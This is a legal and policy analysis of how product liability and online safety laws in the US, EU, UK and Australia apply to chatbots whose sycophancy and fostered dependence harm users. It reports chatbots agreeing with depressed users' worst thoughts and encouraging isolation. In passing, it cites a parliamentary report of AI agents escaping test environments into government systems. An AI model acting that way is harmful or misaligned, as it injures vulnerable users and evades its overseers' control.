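Her design claim is weaker than the Raines'. An ordinary consumer might be surprised, but probably not shocked, that a work assistant agreed that her friends were tired of her. She would do better under the risk-benefit test. Anthropic says it halved sycophancy in relationship advice between two models, which suggests that a safer design was feasible. Kirk and colleagues also found that colder chatbots produced less attachment. The provider could reply that many people value a warm assistant and that she found some of the conversations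 helpful.

The provider would answer her failure-to-warn claim by citing its statement that the assistant is no substitute for professional care. That statement does not warn that the assistant would agree with her worst thoughts night after night, which is the danger she complains of. She would still have to persuade a jury that a better warning would have changed what she did, even though she had ignored several helpline messages.

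Causation would probably decide the case of a user who had three episodes before she used the assistant. Suppose a good study found that this design raises the risk of a crisis by 50%. Out of every 150 crises among its users, 100 would have happened anyway, so there is a two-in-three chance that hers was one of them. She would lose on statistics alone, because she has to show that her crisis more likely than not would not have happened without the assistant. Her transcripts could strengthen her case if they show that her mood fell and she stopped messaging friends soon after particular replies. Her doctors could also testify that this episode was longer or more severe than the others.

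She might also struggle to find a lawyer. If a jury valued her losses at $200,000 and put 30% of the fault on her, she would receive $140,000. After her lawyer took a third, she would have about $93,000, and expert witness fees could use up much of that. To sue, she would have to give the provider's lawyers her psychiatric records and months of private conversations. She would have a reasonable chance of surviving an early motion to dismiss, but on these facts she would be more likely to lose than win at trial.

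### Liability as a regulator

The threat of paying damages affects how companies design products, even if few claimants win. It applies to harm suffered by adults, whom most new chatbot laws protect only lightly, and to harm from uses that the company disclaims. Lawsuits also give claimants access to internal documents and test results that no chatbot regulator in the United States currently has a general right to demand.

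In strict liability cases, California lets a claimant use a company's later safety improvements as evidence that a safer design was possible. OpenAI's trusted contact feature and safety summaries could therefore support claims by people who were harmed before the company introduced those features. The state's Supreme Court thought in 1974 that a mass producer would be foolish to delay an improvement to avoid creating such evidence, because the delay would invite more lawsuits.

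Liability's main weakness is that it comes late. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and 20 months later his parents had no trial date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a jury will judge a model the public stopped using long before. Courts can sometimes act sooner. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). But a court can issue such an order only when an identifiable person is in danger and already knows about the threat.

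Settlements also limit what other people can learn. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including *Garcia*, according to AI Productivity. The families avoided a trial and got certainty, but nobody tested the evidence in public, and no appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's view of speech. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can still pursue companies under laws on deception, whatever a family agrees to.

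Finally, a company that loses may be unable to pay. Futurism reported that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. One large verdict could exceed that amount. Bankruptcy also normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid injury claims have to share what remains after secured lenders are paid.

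If a chatbot provider can't pay damages, claimants can try to sue a richer company as well. Judge Conway let Garcia's claims against Google proceed on the theory that Google had supplied part of the chatbot's technology and knowingly assisted its maker. Such claims would be harder to make against a supplier that had offered only an ordinary cloud service or a freely available model. Legislators could reduce the risk of unpaid damages by requiring chatbot providers to carry insurance, as most states require of drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect a chatbot's safeguards before anyone was hurt.

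## How do European and British product laws treat chatbots?

American judges are still deciding, case by case, whether a chatbot is a product. The EU has mostly settled that question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Britain still relies on a 1987 Act, which most lawyers think does not cover a chatbot used in a browser.

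Product law has two parts, and reform proposals often change only one. Safety regulation sets requirements a company must meet before selling a product, and lets an authority order a recall. Liability law lets an injured person claim compensation. The new directive is liability law, so it does not require anyone to test a chatbot.

### What the directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product under Article 4. Its preamble adds that this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive also covers free versions that a company supplies commercially. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so someone who runs a hobbyist's model on their own computer and confides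 in it may have nobody to sue.

The preamble also excludes "information", such as e-books and media files, and a chatbot's replies look a lot like information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. An injured reader lost because the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

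A chatbot provider could argue that each reply is advice of the same kind. The claimant would respond that her complaint is about the software that produces the replies. That seems persuasive when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user for months, but less so when it gets a single fact wrong. The American judge in *Garcia* similarly distinguished an app's design from its ideas. European courts have not yet decided how they will make this distinction.

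The start date is hard to apply to products that change constantly. The old rules still apply to products already on the market, but the preamble treats a substantial modification as a new release. Replacing the model would probably count, but slightly adjusting its tone probably would not. For the next year or two, claimants may have to show which version they used.

### Which countries have adopted it

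All 27 member states must write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Several parliaments planned to vote in the autumn, so more states have probably finished since.

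Someone in a country that misses the deadline generally can't use the directive against a private company. She would have to sue under the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. She could also try to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but that would be hard for someone recovering from a breakdown.

### The worked claim, from damage to defence

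Suppose the woman with recurrent depression lives in Croatia, and the provider released her version of the assistant after the new rules took effect.

Damage is the easiest step. Article 6 covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. Under the preamble, a doctor must have certified the damage, and it must affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Depression that required a hospital stay meets that description, but losing her friends or spending months lonely without a diagnosis would not. She could claim lost income and medical costs, but compensation for pain and suffering depends on Croatian law.

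Defect is harder to prove. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, considering several factors. Reasonably foreseeable use is one, and it helps her because providers have published figures on emotional conversations. Another is the product's ability to learn or gain new features after release, which Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) identifies as relevant to AI. She could use this factor to raise how the assistant built on what it remembered about her.

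A third factor is the needs of the users for whom the product is intended, so the seller's purpose matters here, though it otherwise has little weight in this law. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that people with pacemakers are entitled to particularly high safety because they are so vulnerable. Everyone with a pacemaker is a heart patient, whereas her provider sells its assistant to people who write emails and fill in spreadsheets. A companion chatbot marketed to lonely people would probably face a stricter standard than her assistant, even if the two behaved identically.

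She could reply that foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of particular groups, and that any assistant with millions of users will have many who are depressed. Her claim would then be about what everyone may expect of a mass-market product, which is a better argument than one about her own needs.

The provider's statement that the assistant is no substitute for professional care would be a weak defence, because under the preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, Article 7 prevents a court from finding a defect merely because a better version came out later. The claimant could use a newer, less sycophantic model to show what was technically possible, but she would need other evidence to prove a defect.

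Article 9, on evidence, may be the most useful part of the directive for her. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to hand over relevant material, where necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. She could ask for internal sycophancy test results and any risk flags the software had put on her account. Courts in many EU countries have traditionally ordered little disclosure. Reed Smith points out that courts will also be able to make a company present its evidence in an understandable form, and that many member states do not protect in-house lawyers' communications. The provider can ask for disclosure too, so she would probably give up as much privacy as she would in California.

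### Where the claim would probably fail

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In certain situations, Article 10 requires the court to presume a point in her favour unless the provider disproves it.

| What the court presumes | What she must show first | Her prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The provider failed to disclose relevant evidence | Depends on the provider, which has every reason to comply |
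| Defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Poor, since few such rules apply to a general chatbot |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | Poor, since agreeing with a user is hardly an obvious malfunction |
| Cause | The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Doubtful, since depression has many causes |
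| Defect, cause or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the point is likely to be true | Her best chance |

Classifying the chatbot as a medical device would change the second row. If the provider had advertised it as helping people manage depression but skipped certification, the provider would have broken safety rules meant to protect patients, and she could argue that the court should presume a defect.

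The last row seems particularly suited to AI. The preamble gives the link between a medicine and an illness as an example of the complexity involved. It also states that a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works. But she must still show that the causal link is likely. In the California example, the chance that the assistant caused the claimant's crisis was only one in three, which is hard to call likely, so she would again need her transcripts and her doctors' evidence. Even if this evidence persuaded the court, the provider could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to her three earlier episodes.

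So the claim would probably fail on causation, as it would in California, although she would have seen more of the provider's evidence than most European claimants have been able to see. Her prospects may also vary by country, because Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" condition. Reed Smith thinks judges may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

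If she proved causation, the provider's defences would be fairly weak. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but AI companies have been publishing research on sycophancy for years, and Finland does not allow this defence. It could not blame a later update, because under the directive a manufacturer remains responsible for software it can still change. Nor could it rely on the liability cap in its terms of use. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and the provider would cite the helpline messages she ignored. It is uncertain whether a judge would consider that fault in someone severely depressed.

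### In Britain, a toy is covered and a browser may not be

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the EU's older directive in British law, and it applies to "goods" and electricity. Its definition of personal injury includes impairment of a person's mental condition. The main obstacle to a claim over a chatbot is that software may not count as goods. In 1996 a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk carrying a faulty program counts as goods, but that the program by itself does not. On that view, a chatbot supplied online would probably fall outside the Act.

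The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on AI liability in July 2026. It concluded that strict liability typically applies only where a company has built AI into a tangible product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which covers an earlier draft, puts chatbots based on language models outside the Act for now. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes.

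British safety regulation has a similar boundary. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers set requirements that products must meet before sale, but defines a product as a tangible item. In November 2025 an American consumer group found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, would discuss sexual topics, and its maker suspended sales. Ministers could use the 2025 Act to regulate a bear like that, and a family could sue its manufacturer under the 1987 Act if a defect injured their child. If the child talked to the same model in a browser, the 2025 Act would not apply and the 1987 Act probably wouldn't either. This is a poor way to sort products by danger, since the harm comes from the words in both cases.

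Within the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A user in Belfast could then bring a product claim over a chatbot, while a user in Liverpool probably could not.

The user in Liverpool would have to sue in negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that a developer may be liable for creating a source of danger, and that continuing to update software may support the argument that it has taken on a duty of care. The taskforce also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. Emotional use is foreseeable, so that limit may not protect the provider in the worked case. But the woman would have to prove carelessness, which the EU directive does not require, and meet the ordinary test of showing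 that the harm would not have happened anyway. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that the taskforce saw no particular difficulty in applying that test to AI in general, but it would be very hard to meet here because this was her fourth episode of depression.

### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 Act. The Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) starts from the view that the Act is "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

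Most of the provisional proposals in the Law Commission's *Product liability* would bring Britain close to the EU, but the proposed definition of a product goes further. It would cover software and AI systems however a company delivers them, as well as the design features of social media and other online platforms. This should make it easier to sue over a feature, such as memory or a persistent persona, without arguing about whether the whole service is a product. The Commission also proposes a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm, which could matter as much to chatbot users as the definition does. If the framework set a high threshold of severity, it could rule out some of the claims that the wider definition would allow.

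For cases where proof is exceptionally difficult, the Commission proposes a presumption of defect, which the producer could rebut, and a mechanism for sharing risk. The presumption alone would not solve the woman's problem, because her difficulty is proving causation. Risk-sharing might solve it if producers had to pay in proportion to the probability that their product caused the harm. A one-in-three chance could then bring her a third of her losses, whereas the ordinary rule gives her nothing. English courts briefly used this kind of proportional liability for asbestos cancers, until Parliament replaced it in 2006 with full liability for each negligent employer. Providers would object, with some reason, that they would be paying many people their product never harmed.

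All of this concerns liability after harm. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate, so a British claimant is unlikely to benefit before 2028.

### Calls for safety evidence before release

Two parliamentary committees have asked for more than that. In November 2026 a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in how the UK governs AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). One is that developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Others are the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, the lack of any power to halt a release, and inadequate liability and redress. The MPs suggested five approaches that may be needed together, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Their report covers both parts of product law,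 but requiring evidence before release would be the larger change, because no British authority can require it of a general chatbot today.

The MPs were mainly worried about the most capable models. Their summary mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems, but not people who confide in chatbots. A model could pass every test for such dangers and still agree with a depressed user for six months. The first gap on the list is the missing definition of acceptable harms, and much would depend on how the government filled it. If the definition covered psychological harm, the tests would also need to run long enough to detect it, since Claude did worse in Anthropic's longer simulated conversations than on single messages.

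Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published a separate report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called for new legislation and argued that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. This is a problem for the maker of a talking toy, which may have little power to inspect the model it licenses. It matters less for ChatGPT or Claude, because the company that built the model also runs the service.

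### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines AI systems to include software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions", and a general chatbot easily meets that definition.

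Under the proposed US AI LEAD Act, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express warranty, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also restrict unconscionable waivers of liability, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years. The bill would cover harm that happened before it passed, which could raise due process concerns, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

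Like the EU directive, the bill would change liability but not pre-sale checks. It would spare claimants the argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which took up much of *Garcia*. It could not remove the free speech defence, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment by calling something a product. The woman in the worked case would also still have to prove causation.

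The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and it was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. In late August, PolicyRisk still listed it as only introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so someone else would then have to reintroduce it.

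## Does an online safety duty of care cover private conversations with a chatbot?

Unlike product liability, online safety law lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers many general chatbots, mostly because they can search the web. But it gives very little protection to an adult whose lawful conversations with a chatbot are making her ill.

### How the Online Safety Act works

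A provider within the Act's scope has four main tasks.

1. It assesses the risk that people will meet illegal content on its service or use the service to commit crimes. If children are likely to use the service, it also assesses the risk from content that is legal but harmful to them.
2. It takes measures to reduce those risks. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list suitable measures, and a provider can choose others if they meet the duty equally well.
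3. It keeps written records of its assessments and measures, and reviews them.
4. It answers to Ofcom, which can demand information, impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the service.

The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, and the whole Act should be in operation by mid-2027, according to Woodhouse's House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom can't resolve an individual's complaint, but it can use complaints as evidence about a provider.

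The Act is narrower than the duty of care its early supporters wanted. An early version of the bill would have made the largest platforms address some legal content harmful to adults. Ministers dropped that part in 2022 after critics said it threatened free speech. They replaced it with tools that let adults filter what they see on the biggest social networks. Otherwise, the Act protects adults mainly from illegal content.

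### Which chatbots are in scope

A chatbot can come under the Act in three ways, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). It can be part of a user-to-user service, where people share messages, images or other content with one another. It can be a search service, which searches more than one website or database. Or it can generate pornographic images, video or audio, in which case its provider must check users' ages.

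| Feature | Examples | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a social network or messaging app | Grok on X, Meta's chatbot in Messenger | User-to-user service |
| Lets people share chatbots they have made | Character.AI | User-to-user service |
| Searches the web | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity | Search service |
| Generates pornographic images, video or audio | Grok | Age checks required |
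| None of these | An app that answers only from its own model | Outside the Act |

None of these features reliably indicates emotional risk. An assistant that searches the web for train times is in scope, but a companion app that talks to lonely people all night may not be. General assistants are unlikely to drop web search to avoid regulation, because users expect it, but a companion app could leave it out and lose little.

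Even when a chatbot is in scope, the Act may not apply to most of what it writes. The legal scholar Cody Rei-Anderson explains in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the duties on user-to-user services concern content that another user may encounter. A reply that only one person sees probably doesn't qualify. The duties on search services concern search results, and a reply that a model composes without searching is not a search result. It is unclear whether the Act covers even the pages that a chatbot looks up without being asked, because the Act defines search results by reference to a user's request.

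Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to find a local support group, and then asks whether her friends are sick of her. The duties probably apply to the list of groups but not to the answer about her friends.

Ofcom has sometimes read the Act more broadly. In a 2024 open letter, it treated anything written by a chatbot that one user had created for others to use as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts that this reading applies when the conversation stays private. Under the Act, providers must also consider how quickly and widely content might spread, which doesn't make sense for a message with only one reader.

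### Grok and Novi

A scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, exposed the gap in January 2026. People had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and many of the images appeared on X. Ofcom opened an investigation into X because, as a social network, X has duties to limit the spread of illegal content. In early February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images in the standalone Grok app, because people using only the app were not sharing anything with other users and the app was not searching the web to make the images.

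Ofcom's power to investigate depended on where the user had made an image, even though the same model could produce the same image elsewhere. Ofcom could still examine whether the standalone app had adequate age checks, because the app could produce pornography.

Ofcom used that third route against a companion service too. Early in 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Novi, a company whose AI characters can produce sexual material, had age checks that kept children out. The investigation was not about whether adults were becoming dependent on the characters.

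The government announced on 16 February that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). Rei-Anderson argues that the word "loophole" understates the problem. The Act is designed to limit the spread of harmful content, so adding chatbots to its list of services would not make its duties suit them.

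### What Parliament changed in 2026

Two Acts passed at the end of April gave ministers new powers over chatbots, but left most of the detail to later regulations.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The section lets ministers extend the illegal content duties to any internet service that can generate AI content, and give Ofcom matching powers to demand information and impose fines. Ministers can exempt some kinds of service and set different rules for others. The power is meant to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit the serious offences that the Act calls priority offences.

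The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says that ministers wanted to act quickly after consulting, without waiting for another bill. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide powers for this purpose. The concern is reasonable, since ministers can rewrite almost any part of the Online Safety Act to pursue those two aims.

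The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 added section 214A, which lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features, for example through age limits, time limits or curfews (Stephenson Harwood, *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*).

The government has been slower to make regulations than to gain the powers to make them. In July 2026 it was still promising to close the gap on illegal content. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have laid draft regulations under section 216A by then. In its *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, the culture department (DCMS) promised the first regulations for children by the end of the year. Those will mainly bar under-16s from social media from spring 2027.

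The Crime and Policing Act also created offences aimed at AI tools that make intimate images or child abuse material (Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*). Another change may improve the evidence about chatbots and suicide. Coroners in England and Wales will have to tell Ofcom about most deaths they investigate of children aged 5 to 17, so that Ofcom can order online services to preserve the child's data. No equivalent duty exists for adult deaths, although most of the early lawsuits over ChatGPT concerned adults.

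### The proposals for children

More than 116,000 people responded to a government consultation on children's lives online. In June 2026 the UK government announced that under-18s would lose access to chatbots whose main purpose is a sexual relationship. General chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were adults to use any sexually explicit features.

In July, the science and technology department (DSIT) went further in *Growing up in the online world* (2026). It plans to make chatbots impose regular breaks on all users under 18, with experts advising on the length and frequency of the breaks. It also promised action on chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice, and would consider banning children from some services if other measures failed. Business and customer service chatbots would be exempt.

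These plans address the right kind of risk. Of those who answered the full consultation, 80% thought chatbots that mimic friendship pose particular risks, though respondents were self-selected and not a representative sample. DSIT mentions emotional dependency and children being discouraged from seeking help, both of which can happen without illegal content. But the duties would no longer protect users once they turned 18.

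Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use chatbots, and that both adults and children turn to them for companionship. The same day, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on what AI companions could mean for online safety. Ofcom can study the subject more freely than it can act on it, because Parliament decides its powers.

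Private chatbot conversations are also not named among Ofcom's current priorities, which its head of online safety lists in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (Griffiths, 2026) as protecting children, removing illegal content, especially hate and terrorism, and protecting women and girls.

### Lawful talk that makes an adult worse

Once ministers use section 216A, the illegal content duties could apply to every general chatbot, but they would still not cover most of the conversations that worry psychiatrists.

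Stephenson Harwood describes material that encourages self-harm or suicide as dangerous but not illegal when a chatbot generates it. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain and a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, but in England and Wales a person commits the offence only if they mean to encourage or assist a suicide. Under the Act, when software writes the words, the provider must consider the state of mind of whoever controls the software. A company that trained its model to be agreeable did not intend anyone to die, so the provider could conclude that even a reply encouraging suicide was not illegal content.

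Ministers may be able to fix this part of the problem. Section 216A lets them amend any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot or automated tool, and the test of intent seems to be one. They could perhaps require providers to judge a chatbot's words as if a person had written them with the necessary intent.

Section 216A covers only illegal content and priority offences, so ministers could not use it to create a duty covering despair or delusion in general. No law prohibits agreeing with someone that their friends dislike them, that their colleagues are watching them or that they have made a great scientific discovery, and some of these statements might be true. Parliament would have to pass another Act to create such a duty.

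### Australia's codes and its planned duty

Australia's Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code covers chatbots that can produce harmful material. Industry bodies drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approved it and can enforce it. Penalties can reach nearly A$50 million. Fraser and colleagues think this arrangement combines the industry's technical knowledge with enforcement, but warn that a regulator working so closely with companies may come to favour them.

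The Australian Code applies to chatbots because of what they can generate, so it covers general assistants without anyone having to show that they offer search or let users share content. A provider must assess the risk that its system will produce restricted material such as pornography, self-harm content or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is medium, the provider can either restrict access by age or make such output less likely.

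Providers must also handle complaints, employ trust and safety staff and report to the Commissioner each year. The Code also covers sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to follow Australian law. This rule could affect some of the downloadable models that people might switch to if mainstream chatbots became stricter, but it would have little effect on copies already downloaded.

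The Code contains few measures about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. It is mostly designed to keep restricted material away from children, and an adult could form a damaging attachment without seeing any such material. Fraser and colleagues note that the Commissioner can issue guidance on risk assessments, which could add dependency to those assessments without a new law.

A bill for a digital duty of care would go further. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 October 2026, after the government accepted an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent MP. The amendment expands the bill's list of harms to include chatbot material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The opposition Coalition had said it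 would not support the bill, which then went to the Senate.

The amendment would apply only to a chatbot that both simulates intimacy and encourages a child to depend on it, although headlines described it as a ban on emotional intimacy. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that it would not stop children from using chatbots. The amendment is unusual because it treats a relationship as the harm, whatever the individual messages contain. Like the British proposals, this part of the bill protects only children.

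### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest of any online safety law to covering lawful conversations with adults. Its strictest duties apply to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet these duties.

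Under the DSA, a very large service must assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from its design and from the way people use it. The risks listed in Article 34 include serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental wellbeing, and the list isn't limited to children or to illegal content. The preamble also mentions interface designs that may encourage behavioural addictions. Independent auditors must check the provider's work every year, approved researchers can request data, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

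The assessment covers how people use a service, so a provider can't exclude emotional use by calling its product a work tool, as it largely can under medical device law.

However, the duties may apply to only part of ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. A conversation about loneliness may never trigger a search, so OpenAI could argue that such conversations fall outside the designated service. The Commission could reply that search is now built into the product and that the same model writes answers with and without it. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of these questions to become clear only as the Commission supervises OpenAI.

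Under the narrow reading, the DSA would have much the same defect as the British Act. Under the broad reading, OpenAI would have to explain in writing how ChatGPT affects adults' mental health, and an auditor would check the explanation. The strictest duties would still not apply to smaller assistants, even if their conversations were more harmful.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

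Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company does not have to intend the distortion, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

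This ban applies to any AI system on the EU market, with or without a search function, but it mostly defines vulnerability by membership in fixed groups. A long-lasting mental illness can count as a disability, so recurrent depression might qualify. Grief after a death or a few bad weeks at work probably would not, unless they also put the person in a difficult social or economic situation.

The word "exploit" is another obstacle. A companion app that detected loneliness and used it to sell a more expensive subscription would be a fairly clear case of exploitation. A general chatbot that agrees too readily with everyone is harder to fit under the ban because it treats depressed and cheerful users the same way. A regulator could argue that a company exploits vulnerable users if it knows that agreement harms them and keeps the design because it makes people return. That would be difficult to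 prove, and the ban seems better suited to predatory products than to ordinary sycophancy.

### Content and relationships

A duty about content concerns whether particular messages are harmful. The provider can define categories of harmful message, train software to recognise them and block the messages it flags. A regulator can test the result by sending the chatbot a few thousand prompts and counting the harmful replies.

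A duty about the relationship concerns what happens between the user and the chatbot over time. For example, a user says on Monday that a friend cancelled dinner, and the chatbot replies that this must have hurt. On Thursday it agrees that the friend has been distant. Two weeks later it tells the user he doesn't have to keep trying with people who let him down. A content moderator would pass all three replies, and a kind friend might have written any of them. Any harm would come from hundreds of such replies with nobody to disagree.

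Providers have gone further than most legislators in addressing risks in the relationship between user and chatbot. Fraser and colleagues describe OpenAI's published instructions for its models, which include respecting users' relationships with other people and not affirming baseless beliefs. They regard OpenAI's approach as the most advanced attempt to address these risks. But it is voluntary, and outsiders can see little of how the company applies it.

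Regulators would find a relationship duty harder to enforce because they would have to simulate months of conversation, or compare groups of users over time, and then decide how much dependence is too much. People also depend on friends, partners and priests, and this isn't usually called a harm. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of dependency is contested and that nobody knows how common it is, but they think the most serious cases justify acting before these questions are settled.

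### The argument for an open-ended duty

Fraser and colleagues argue that even if a legislature tries to list every relationship risk, it should also impose a general duty on companion chatbot providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests.

One argument for a duty of care is that a provider earns money when people keep talking, while families and health services bear much of the burden if someone becomes isolated or ill. On this view, the harm is like pollution from a factory that keeps the profit while its neighbours breathe the smoke. The provider also knows far more than the user about how the product works, and can change the chatbot's personality overnight. In several areas of law, people who benefit from others' reliance, such as trustees and employers, owe them more in return.

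They also think that lists of specific risks will always be incomplete. Few legislators in 2022 would have listed a chatbot's tendency to agree with users. Under a general duty, a provider that discovered a new danger would have to respond without waiting for the law to be amended. Specific rules would remain for known dangers. Regulators and companies would develop guidance together, but following it would not automatically prove that a provider had met its duty.

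Britain has been cited as an example of how a duty of care can go wrong. It began with a broad duty, but pressure for certainty turned that into fairly specific rules, which protect companies that follow them from liability. A provider can therefore do everything the Online Safety Act requires and still have no obligation to consider an adult who talks to its chatbot late at night.

The proposal combines a duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm with a much stronger duty to act in the user's best interests. Reasonable care is a familiar standard that a company can meet while pursuing its own profit. A duty to act in someone's best interests, like a trustee's, generally requires putting that person first, and it is hard to see how a company could do that while also trying to increase the time people spend with its product. Fraser and colleagues leave the details of the duty to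 later work. They also address it to companies that sell companionship, although they want chatbot laws to include ChatGPT. For a general assistant, the duty of reasonable care seems easier to defend.

### Objections

A provider could reasonably ask what "reasonable steps" means before facing a fine for not taking them. Without an answer, its safest response may be to refuse any conversation about mental health. Supporters can point out that Parliament has required British employers since 1974 to protect their workers' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and that inspectors, guidance and court decisions gradually gave that phrase a meaning. But a crushed hand is easier to recognise than harm from a friendship with a chatbot, and there is still little evidence on which chatbot designs cause injury. A regulator would probably need to publish guidance and allow a period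 without fines, as the Gambling Commission did with its financial risk assessments.

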